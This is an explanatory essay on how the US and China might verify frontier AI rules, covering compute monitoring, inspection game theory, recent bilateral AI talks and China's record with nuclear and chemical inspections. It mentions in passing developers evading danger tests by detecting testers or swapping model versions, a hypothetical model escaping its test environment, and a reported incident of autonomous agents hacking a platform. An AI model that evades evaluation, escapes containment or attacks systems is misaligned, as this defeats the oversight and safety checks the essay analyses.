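# Verifying frontier AI between the United States and China: what each side might accept

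## What would the two countries verify, and why is it hard between rivals?

Verifying frontier AI means using evidence other than a developer's or government's word to check that the builders of frontier models follow agreed rules. "Frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. The United States and China lead that work. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a Perry World House paper mainly about nuclear weapons, describes China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States.

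Both governments could have reasons to want limits on frontier AI, since some of the dangers, such as easier access to weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over an AI system, cross borders. But a state that holds back alone may fall behind, and a rival's promise to hold back too offers little protection. A limit would therefore need checks that work even if one side tries to cheat, and both governments would have to allow those checks inside their own companies and data centres.

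### One imagined rule

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that no company in either country may release a frontier model widely until the model has passed agreed danger tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), uses nearly the same rule as an example. The tests in that example would measure how far a model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before large-scale deployment.

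A model under this rule starts with a training run, which uses compute, meaning chips and time on them. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The run produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips without the company's help, so copying the file amounts to stealing the model. Some companies publish the file for anyone to download. The danger tests for these open-weight models would have to come before publication, because nobody can recall the copies.

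Before release, the company's government would make a declaration, a formal statement of what the country's developers hold and what they have done with it. The other government would then want to check the declaration. It might ask for model access, which ranges from sending the model questions to examining its weights, or for an on-site inspection, in which its own people visit the laboratory or data centre.

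Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing a model once it is on sale would not be enough. Such tests don't cover models that a company or an army runs in private. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and give them tamer answers. And the other side may need to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour, for instance whether someone has trained its safeguards away. Inspectors also can't judge a model's danger just by examining its weights. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to another party.

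The scientists on the board see more promise in compute. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. The hardware sits in large buildings, where people can count it. Few companies have enough for frontier training, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Algorithms and data leave a much smaller physical trace, and electricity has too many other uses for a power bill to prove that a site is training AI.

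### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. One is to show that declared computing was what its owner said it was and complied with the rule. The other is to show that no large-scale undeclared computing exists. If both claims are true, all large-scale computing in the country complied.

Under the imagined rule, a company could defeat the check on declared computing in two ways. It could lie about the model by sending testers a harmless version and releasing another, so inspectors would have to establish that the declared training run produced the weights they are examining. Or it could tell the truth and still break the rule, for example by openly declaring a release and hoping nobody notices that the required test is missing. In that case, inspectors would have to run or review the danger tests themselves.

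The search for undeclared computing also has two parts. The first is to look for undeclared jobs in known data centres. A company might, for example, serve an untested model to a government customer at night. To rule this out, inspectors need an account of what the chips were doing, with no large gaps in time. The second is to look for data centres that a company may have built without the other side knowing, perhaps with its own government's help.

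A cheat needs only one of these routes and will pick the one where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement is therefore about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the overall chance of catching a cheat would be about 20 per cent. Spending more on tests of declared models does little for an agreement whose weak point is hidden chips. This rule of thumb leaves out a cheat who spreads small violations over several routes.

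*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, includes an estimate that outsiders can detect a hidden site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The estimate rests on a single analysis that does not establish the smallest site outsiders could detect, and there is little research on active concealment. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of high-end chips running for several months. That scope suits a rule on wide release, since serving a model to millions of people takes many chips. It does not cover a small unit running one untested model for a few operators, and Baker and colleagues concede that frontier AI may be dangerous without large-scale deployment.

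Any fixed threshold also gets harder to enforce over time. Chips become faster and more plentiful and training methods more efficient, so each year a given violation needs a smaller installation. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the frontier while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later spread. They do not expect it to hold back a particular capability permanently.

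Some declarations reveal much more than others. A list of who owns which data centres is moderately sensitive. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full declaration of use, as Baker and colleagues describe it, would include weights, training data and code. These are the company's most valuable secrets, and a rival who obtained them would benefit immediately. The proposal therefore depends on technology that would let the other side test the declared material without being able to read or copy it.

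### Two meanings of nuclear verification

People who write about AI verification often borrow from nuclear history, where "verification" refers to two different activities. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns that AI thinkers tend to switch between them without noticing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspection body in Vienna, checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. These checks, known as safeguards, are meant to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of material towards weapons, and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Arms-control verification works between states that already own weapons and have agreed to limit them, and each wants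 to know whether the other has kept to the limit. Methods vary by treaty. The system for detecting nuclear tests works entirely at a distance, while the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 put inspectors on the rival's soil. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

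The IAEA model is attractive for AI because private companies build most frontier models for civilian customers. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* goes through the agency's methods one by one as a possible guide. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, as the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021) explains. The United States and China are among the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, which have no such duty. These states volunteer some civilian sites, and the agency selects a few. According to the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, the purpose was to calm fears that safeguards would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The 2022 list of safeguarded sites, reproduced by Hiroshima for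 Peace, contained a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China and one storage facility in the United States.

So the IAEA's record offers little evidence of how much either country would let a foreign inspector see of a capability it is racing to build. Under the imagined rule on danger tests, each government would police its own companies and then have to satisfy itself that the other's policing was real. *How to Catch a GPU* does not analyze that second step. The arms-control tradition that might supply it has also weakened. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House doubts that the treaty-based methods of the superpower era can be rebuilt among three nuclear peers.

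An international AI agency founded by the United States and China would face the problem of verification between rivals from its first day, because its founders would also be the two states most in need of inspection. Unless they first agree on what each may check in the other, the agency would have either no authority over frontier AI or authority that neither founder trusts. This is a reason to settle mutual verification before creating the agency.

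### The transparency-security trade-off

Rivals often refuse such checks even when both would gain from a limit that held. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they refuse because inspectors see more than they came to check. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its good behaviour can always let the other side look.

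Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement has to meet two requirements at once. The transparency requirement is that inspection must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. The tension between the two is the transparency-security trade-off.

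Coe and Vaynman derive the transparency requirement from a bargaining game in which one state might arm in secret and the other watches. Write *k* for the cost of trying to arm during one period, λ for the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and τ for the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus that an agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war. *G* is what new weapons would be worth to the arming state, compared with its position under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the next period relative to this one. An agreement can deter secret arming only if

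δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward for good behaviour that the watcher can offer, multiplied by the chance that the arming state loses that reward if it cheats, either because the cheating is detected or because the new weapons appear. The right side is the net expected gain from cheating. Faster or more decisive weapons raise the right side and so require a higher τ. If satellites and spies already provide a high enough τ, the states can do without inspectors. If not, the state under suspicion has to grant access, and the security requirement limits how much it will grant. Sometimes that limit is below the necessary τ, and then no agreement is possible.

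If inspections revealed compliance and nothing else, the two states could in theory always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could keep opening up until detection was good enough. On this theory, mistrust blocks arms control only when inspections could also expose other secrets close to what is being inspected. But the theory assumes that enough openness would make detection certain. For AI, Baker and colleagues think that clever operators could probably get round the current generation of technical checks on chips until much more research is done. Even a state willing to show everything might therefore be unable, for now, to prove that it is complying.

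Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, including the years between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships in those years, because the ships took years to build and spies could count them in the dockyard. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory for civilian aircraft could soon switch to making bombers, and telling the two apart would have taken inspectors. Britain resisted such inspections for fear of exposing how little it had in its stores. A frontier data centre resembles a warship in that it is large, expensive and slow to build. But its use can change quickly, like that of an aircraft factory, since the same chips can run a tested model one day and an untested one the next. This suggests that each country could learn a fair amount about the other's biggest sites by its own means, but would need the other's cooperation to learn what the sites are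 used for.

If a Chinese ministry or an American company turns inspectors away from a laboratory, the refusal will be weak evidence of cheating, because an honest party with valuable secrets might do the same. Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the service that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

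Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off or politics is the main obstacle. Panda and McKeon hold that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, both domestic and international. Coe and Vaynman respond to a similar claim by arguing that domestic politics becomes hostile to agreements because the trade-off is severe, as each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. The disagreement matters in practice because better inspection methods should lead to agreements if the trade-off is the main obstacle, but may go unused for years if politics is.

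### How much detection is enough?

Checks can deter cheating without being perfect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development between two rival powers. In the main example, each government assigns a value of 2.5 to a pause that both sides observe, 1.0 to an open race, and 3.2 to a secret advance that goes unanswered. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up with the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating is then no better than complying if the chance of timely detection is about 32 per cent.

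Gan says the underlying values are illustrative, so the 32 per cent shows only that the threshold can lie well below certainty. A government that cheated at that threshold would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. The other side also has to discover the cheating early enough to act. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so in the example the country that is behind would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but two years into the pause it would need only 5.74 months.

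Gan's model also has an upper limit on monitoring, set by how much each country will spend on it. That spending covers resources, and the model leaves out the security risk of transparency. Coe and Vaynman include the risk of exposing secrets but treat the inspection budget as negligible. That risk probably matters more than the budget for AI laboratories, because a single copied file can contain the product of an enormous training run.

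The secrets lost to inspection can sink an agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two rival states, North and South, are considering a rule on danger tests. A state that cheats gains 10 but loses 40 if the other side catches it. If the probability of detection is *d*, the expected penalty is 40*d*, so cheating has no expected benefit once *d* reaches 10/40, or 0.25. The agreement is worth 8 to each state before any loss of secrets. North would lose secrets worth 20*d* to inspection, so it will accept any *d* up to 8/20, or 0.4. South keeps more of its military work in the same buildings as its AI, so it would lose 40*d*. It will accept a *d* of at most 8/40, or 0.2, which is too low to deter cheating.

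| Detection probability *d* | Expected penalty for cheating (must reach 10) | North's net gain | South's net gain | South's net gain if the check leaks half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 0 | −8 | 0 |

At an inspection level of 0.2, the most South will accept, both states would still be tempted to cheat. At 0.25, neither would gain by cheating, but South would be worse off than with no agreement. No level of inspection works for both states, even though both want the rule and neither is necessarily planning to break it.

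Three changes could make the deal possible. A penalty above 50 would bring the necessary detection below 0.2. North could also pay South between 2 and 3 to accept inspection at 0.25, but the payment would not stop North from using what its inspectors learned, which is the central danger in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The most direct remedy is an inspection method that reveals less. If a new method halves South's loss to 20*d*, South too will accept any level up to 0.4, and both sides could agree on any level from 0.25 to 0.4.

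The negotiators of the INF Treaty found a check of this sort. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter American plants. It later offered a narrower arrangement, with access to a single production facility and a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Both governments signed knowing that some violations might go undetected. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar check for a US-China AI treaty, in which one country runs an agreed test on its own private data and the other can trust the result without seeing the data. Some recent AI chips already have a feature meant for this purpose, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would protect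 secrets from every state-level attacker.

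## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. According to the United States, they also agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. They have announced no limit on building or releasing frontier models, and none of the AI commitments either government has published includes a right to verify.

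| Date and place | Commitment on AI | Who announced it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | None; officials exchanged views | Each government gave its own account | Nothing |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Nothing |
| May 2026, Beijing | None formalised; a dialogue was under discussion | Press reports | Nothing |
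| September 2026, Washington | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly the same words | Whether the talks happen and whether anyone answers the channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | The United States | Nothing |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | President Trump, in a reported interview | Nothing |

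### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow, since each country can still use AI for early warning or to advise the people who decide. It would also be very hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program gives the launch order, which depends on software and procedures inside the command system. A rival who could examine that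 system closely enough to confirm the pledge might also learn how to disable it, an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Reciprocity describes the relationship as a whole, but either government could later invoke it if the other asked for inspections without offering any. The visit yielded little on AI. Officials discussed a formal dialogue but did not set one up, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two leaders signed nothing on guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A Fudan University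 commentary (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and might meet again in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the exchange as part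 of consultations on economic and trade issues.

China accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November, and provides for a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly identical text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side.

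The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, though in most writing on AI "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to adopt the new term, but the Chinese foreign ministry's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference doesn't seem to affect the substance, but it is a reason to compare both governments' texts before treating anything as agreed.

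Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Under the published wording, each government decides what to report. In July 2026, about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Washington might have treated that as a private company's security problem, but if the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing would surely have expected to be told.

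A government that receives a warning through the channel has only the sender's word for it, so the channel is not a form of verification. It could still produce some evidence over time, because each country will learn of some incidents independently, from attacks on its own networks, the press or its spies. If the warnings it receives match what it already knows, it has some reason to believe the ones it can't confirm, but it has reason to doubt the channel if it keeps discovering serious incidents that the other side never mentioned. This comparison works only for incidents whose effects reach the outside world. If a model escaped its test environment but never left the company's network, the incident would probably stay secret.

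Analysts disagree about how much trust such an arrangement needs. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the dialogue will become substantive only after the two sides have built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that the two countries need only acknowledge that they are vulnerable to the same accidents to set up the incident channel, without building strategic trust first. Sun would start with named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. His argument seems the better one for a crisis channel, which is meant to stop rivals from misreading each other. But an agreed channel can still fail. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

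Lim and Kok also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the channel is easily achievable but notes that it gives private companies no role. This matters because companies run most frontier systems and will often be the first to know when something goes wrong. Unless they are required to tell their government quickly, its officials may have nothing to pass on through the channel.

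Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts saw value in the new working-level contacts.

It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing what he expected it to cover, and said the two presidents' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI there on 19 November, but Xinhua's accounts of the meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue. Their conversation may have been the promised exchange, or the exchange may have been delayed.

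### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) attributes this call to Xi alone, and the agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The agency's longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. Neither version mentions military AI.

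The account of the military commitment comes from Bessent, who spoke on the American channel CNBC the next day. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

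These formulas would permit different weapons. Suppose a warship's defensive gun detects an incoming missile and fires before anyone can react. The gun would break an agreement based on the first formula, because nobody took part in the decision to fire. The other two would probably allow it, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a hundred targets with one keystroke is involved in the decision, though few people would call that control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

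The Shenzhen pledge would cover far more than the Lima one, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the Lima commitment, while only an American official has described the Shenzhen pledge, in a television interview. Beijing may well accept it, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. Still, an American negotiator who accused China of breaking the pledge would have no Chinese text to cite.

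The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. According to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report on the financial news site BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, then added that "we didn't get into the definition". Neither Xinhua's accounts nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview includes the phrase "minimum guardrails". At most, the agreement is a shared interest in having some rule.

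### The terms that Yuyuantantian posted

Beijing's most specific public terms came on 30 August 2026, three weeks before the New York talks, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, posted conditions for any "substantive" discussion. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account often signals official policy thinking. Because the post is not a formal position, Beijing can test a demand in public and drop it later without reversing an official statement.

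One condition was that the participants jointly distinguish between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". Many disputes between the two countries involve both. For example, Chinese officials worry that someone could use Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, as a weapon against China, but they also ask why Anthropic won't let China use it for normal purposes. The post portrayed American AI policy as part of a wider effort to contain China's technological rise, whereas Washington describes many of the same measures as matters of national security.

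Washington and Beijing could most easily draw a joint line around dangers that benefit neither government. Tests of whether a model helps private groups build biological weapons, like those in the imagined rule, would fall clearly on the security side. Tests of hacking ability would be much more contentious, because both states want that ability.

The other condition was that the United States must prove that its AI companies are bound by the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's summary does not specify what "same" refers to, but the rest of the post suggests a complaint about double standards. The post accuses Washington of trying to make its own safety boundaries the default rules for the whole world while "repeatedly" backing away from upholding them at home. It also accuses Anthropic's Claude of covertly monitoring users and transmitting website domains without permission.

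This is in effect a demand for verification, and Washington could meet part of it without admitting inspectors. If Congress passed a law requiring danger tests and outside audits, Chinese officials could read the law, the published audits and any related court cases to confirm that the duty existed and was enforced. To learn whether a particular company had tested the model it actually released, they would need some form of access to the company. Under the terms Bloomberg reports, only the American side would have to provide proof. A reciprocal version would require Beijing to show that its own rules bind Chinese companies.

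China did not publicly insist on these terms when it agreed to the AI dialogue less than four weeks later. Neither government's announcement mentioned rules, disclosure or audits for American companies. Either the terms were an opening negotiating position or Beijing does not yet regard the dialogue as substantive. China's tone had also softened. Two days after the foreign ministry published the summit's results, Anadolu Agency published *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

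### Washington's position

Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in the 10 November speech he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

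In this modest form of transparency, each government would explain how it tests models without handing over the models or necessarily the results. Little would leak, but some details would have to stay private, because a full list of dangerous test questions could help an attacker, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. The exchange would help prepare for the imagined rule, since the two countries can't require the same danger tests until each knows what the other's tests measure. But Beijing would not learn from it whether any American company has to run the tests.

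Bessent's remarks in the CNBC interview suggest reluctance to pause development. He said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A pause that both sides observed would in principle preserve that lead. But in Gan's model, secret catching-up gets faster the longer a pause lasts, so a government that regards its lead as its main protection would want very good detection before it agreed to stop. Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on any means of detection.

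Trump has been more openly opposed to rules. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that Trump has also said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. In Shenzhen, he again spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

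Trump's opposition to global rules does not necessarily rule out a narrow deal with China alone. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials discussing guardrails while the president rejected them in public. His opposition does make the Yuyuantantian terms hard to meet, because they call for binding rules on American companies. Washington currently offers to exchange testing methods, without proof that either side uses them. The post from Beijing's side calls for proof only from American companies, whereas reciprocal verification would require it from both sides.

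## What foreign inspections has China accepted and refused?

China has accepted some foreign inspections and refused others, although a common claim in arms-control debates is that it rejects on-site inspection. Foreign inspectors have visited civilian chemical plants in China more than 500 times, the IAEA inspects some Chinese nuclear sites, and in 2022 American regulators read unredacted files from the auditors of Chinese companies. But China refused a World Health Organization (WHO) study that would have audited laboratories in Wuhan. No inspection it has accepted gave a rival access to a technology as valuable as frontier AI, so the terms on which it accepted inspections matter more than the number of visits.

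### The nuclear test ban

China set out its views on inspection most fully in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, during the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report on Stanford University's website, these were the first important talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China took part in from start to finish. Late in the talks, the Chinese delegation held firm on two issues, one of which was the possible abuse of on-site inspections.

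The treaty relies first on a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves, sounds and radioactive particles. If something looks suspicious, members can ask the country concerned to explain, and they can request an inspection of the site. China wanted inspection to be a rare last resort. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), China proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, then up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare. Under the proposal, a first inspection could last 15 days and a more intrusive second one 30 days. Each would need a two-thirds vote in the treaty's executive council.

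Several other states wanted similar obstacles to inspections. India and Pakistan also called for compulsory consultation, and Russia called for a two-thirds vote. Israel, which feared repeated demands to see its nuclear facility at Dimona, wanted the right to exclude sensitive sites altogether. The United States pushed for a quicker procedure and a presumption of full access, partly because the traces of a test can disperse while states debate whether to inspect.

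The chairman's draft of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty let a simple majority of the 51-member council, or 26 votes, send inspectors. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador, replied that an inspection was a matter of substance and should need two-thirds, or 34 votes, and warned that China could not sign the treaty as drafted. In August 1996 China and the United States settled on "at least 30 affirmative votes", halfway between the two. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) notes that this was the only substantive change to a text that the United States had insisted should not be reopened.

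China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council. North America and Europe hold 17 of the seats. The final rule requires 30 votes in favour of an inspection, so if all 17 voted to inspect a Chinese site, they would need 13 more votes. Under the chairman's draft, they would have needed nine more. Abstentions help China because they don't count towards the 30.

This safeguard would be hard to copy in an AI agreement between two states, because it depends on members that belong to neither side. With only two members, either neither can block the other's inspections, or each has a veto that makes the other's right to inspect worthless. A yearly quota of inspections or a neutral body that screened requests would limit abuse without a vote.

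China also said it would not accept an inspection triggered by national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and intercepted signals. It called these means selective and subjective. The United States has far more of them than most countries, and China complained of having suffered from false American intelligence. In 1993, for example, Washington insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials, advised by American experts, searched the ship with China's agreement and found no such cargo.

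China gave way on this point and signed the treaty, which lets members support a request for inspection with information from national technical means, provided they gather it in line with international law and respect for sovereignty. The negotiators understood this wording to exclude espionage. The precedent matters for AI because the search for hidden data centres would probably rely on satellites and other intelligence.

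The Chinese delegation also offered generous access when this could help it get something it wanted. It hoped to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation, which critics saw as a cover for weapons work. In response, Sha offered to allow international monitors on site "for the whole process". The other states still refused, and China settled for a clause that lets states raise the subject at a future conference.

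Nobody has yet used the inspection rules of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force. China signed the treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate. Each host state owns and runs its own stations, and the data go to an international centre in Vienna. China will host 12 facilities, five of which were certified when the head of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, first visited the country, according to the CTBTO. China has also helped to develop inspection methods. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that China donated two detectors for radioactive gases to a large inspection exercise in 2014.

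### Chemical plants and nuclear sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has given China far more experience with inspectors. It bans all chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are also used to make plastics, medicines or pesticides. Members therefore declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a selection of them. The OPCW decides which of the more sensitive plants to revisit based on risk, and chooses plants in the less sensitive categories largely by weighted random selection. AMC Insights (2026) estimates that about 100 inspectors do this work across the convention's 193 members.

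By the end of 2024, China had received 701 of these inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. That is about 18 industrial inspections a year, more than any other member has received. The figures are China's own, but Chinese officials have made the same claim to the OPCW, which carried out the inspections and would know if it were false.

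The total partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, and a count of visits does not show how much the inspectors saw. Visits to declared plants also cannot rule out undeclared ones, and the US State Department has repeatedly questioned whether China gave a full account of its past chemical weapons programme. The convention lets any member with such suspicions demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. China accepted this rule, which is much harsher on the inspected state than the one it later negotiated for nuclear tests. No member has demanded a challenge inspection in almost three decades.

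China's complaints about the routine visits concern workload and discretion. In a position paper submitted to the convention's review conference, China (2023) asked for simpler procedures, less "arbitrary discretion" in judging results and fewer repeat visits to plants that make a common type of flame retardant. It also wanted inspections spread more evenly across countries. Once inspectors have visited all the plants in smaller countries, more of the remaining visits fall on countries with many plants left to inspect. Together, these requests would reduce China's share of inspections without ending them.

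The pandemic disrupted OPCW inspections in China. In 2022 the OPCW's director-general said that China's travel restrictions would prevent the organisation from completing its inspection plan for the year. Tan (2022), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Tan Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, rejected the criticism as contrary to the facts and asked the OPCW to respect China's Covid rules. For a period, a domestic health policy overrode a treaty duty, and the OPCW could do little except complain. Inspectors eventually returned, and China later said that it had opened five temporary points of entry and accepted visits during public holidays.

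China keeps much more control over IAEA inspections. In 1985 it was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not opened any civilian site to the agency, and its offer to do so surprised other delegates, the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported. Under the resulting agreement, published in Spanish as the IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988* (1989), China writes the list from which the agency picks its sites, and can add or remove sites. China can also reject individual inspectors, and can withdraw nuclear material from inspection by giving notice. If it considers a design especially sensitive, the agency has to study the documents in China and leave them there.

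At the sites it selects, the agency audits the operator's accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors take their own measurements and calculate how much material is unaccounted for, within a stated margin of error. Seals and cameras help show that nobody has moved anything between visits.

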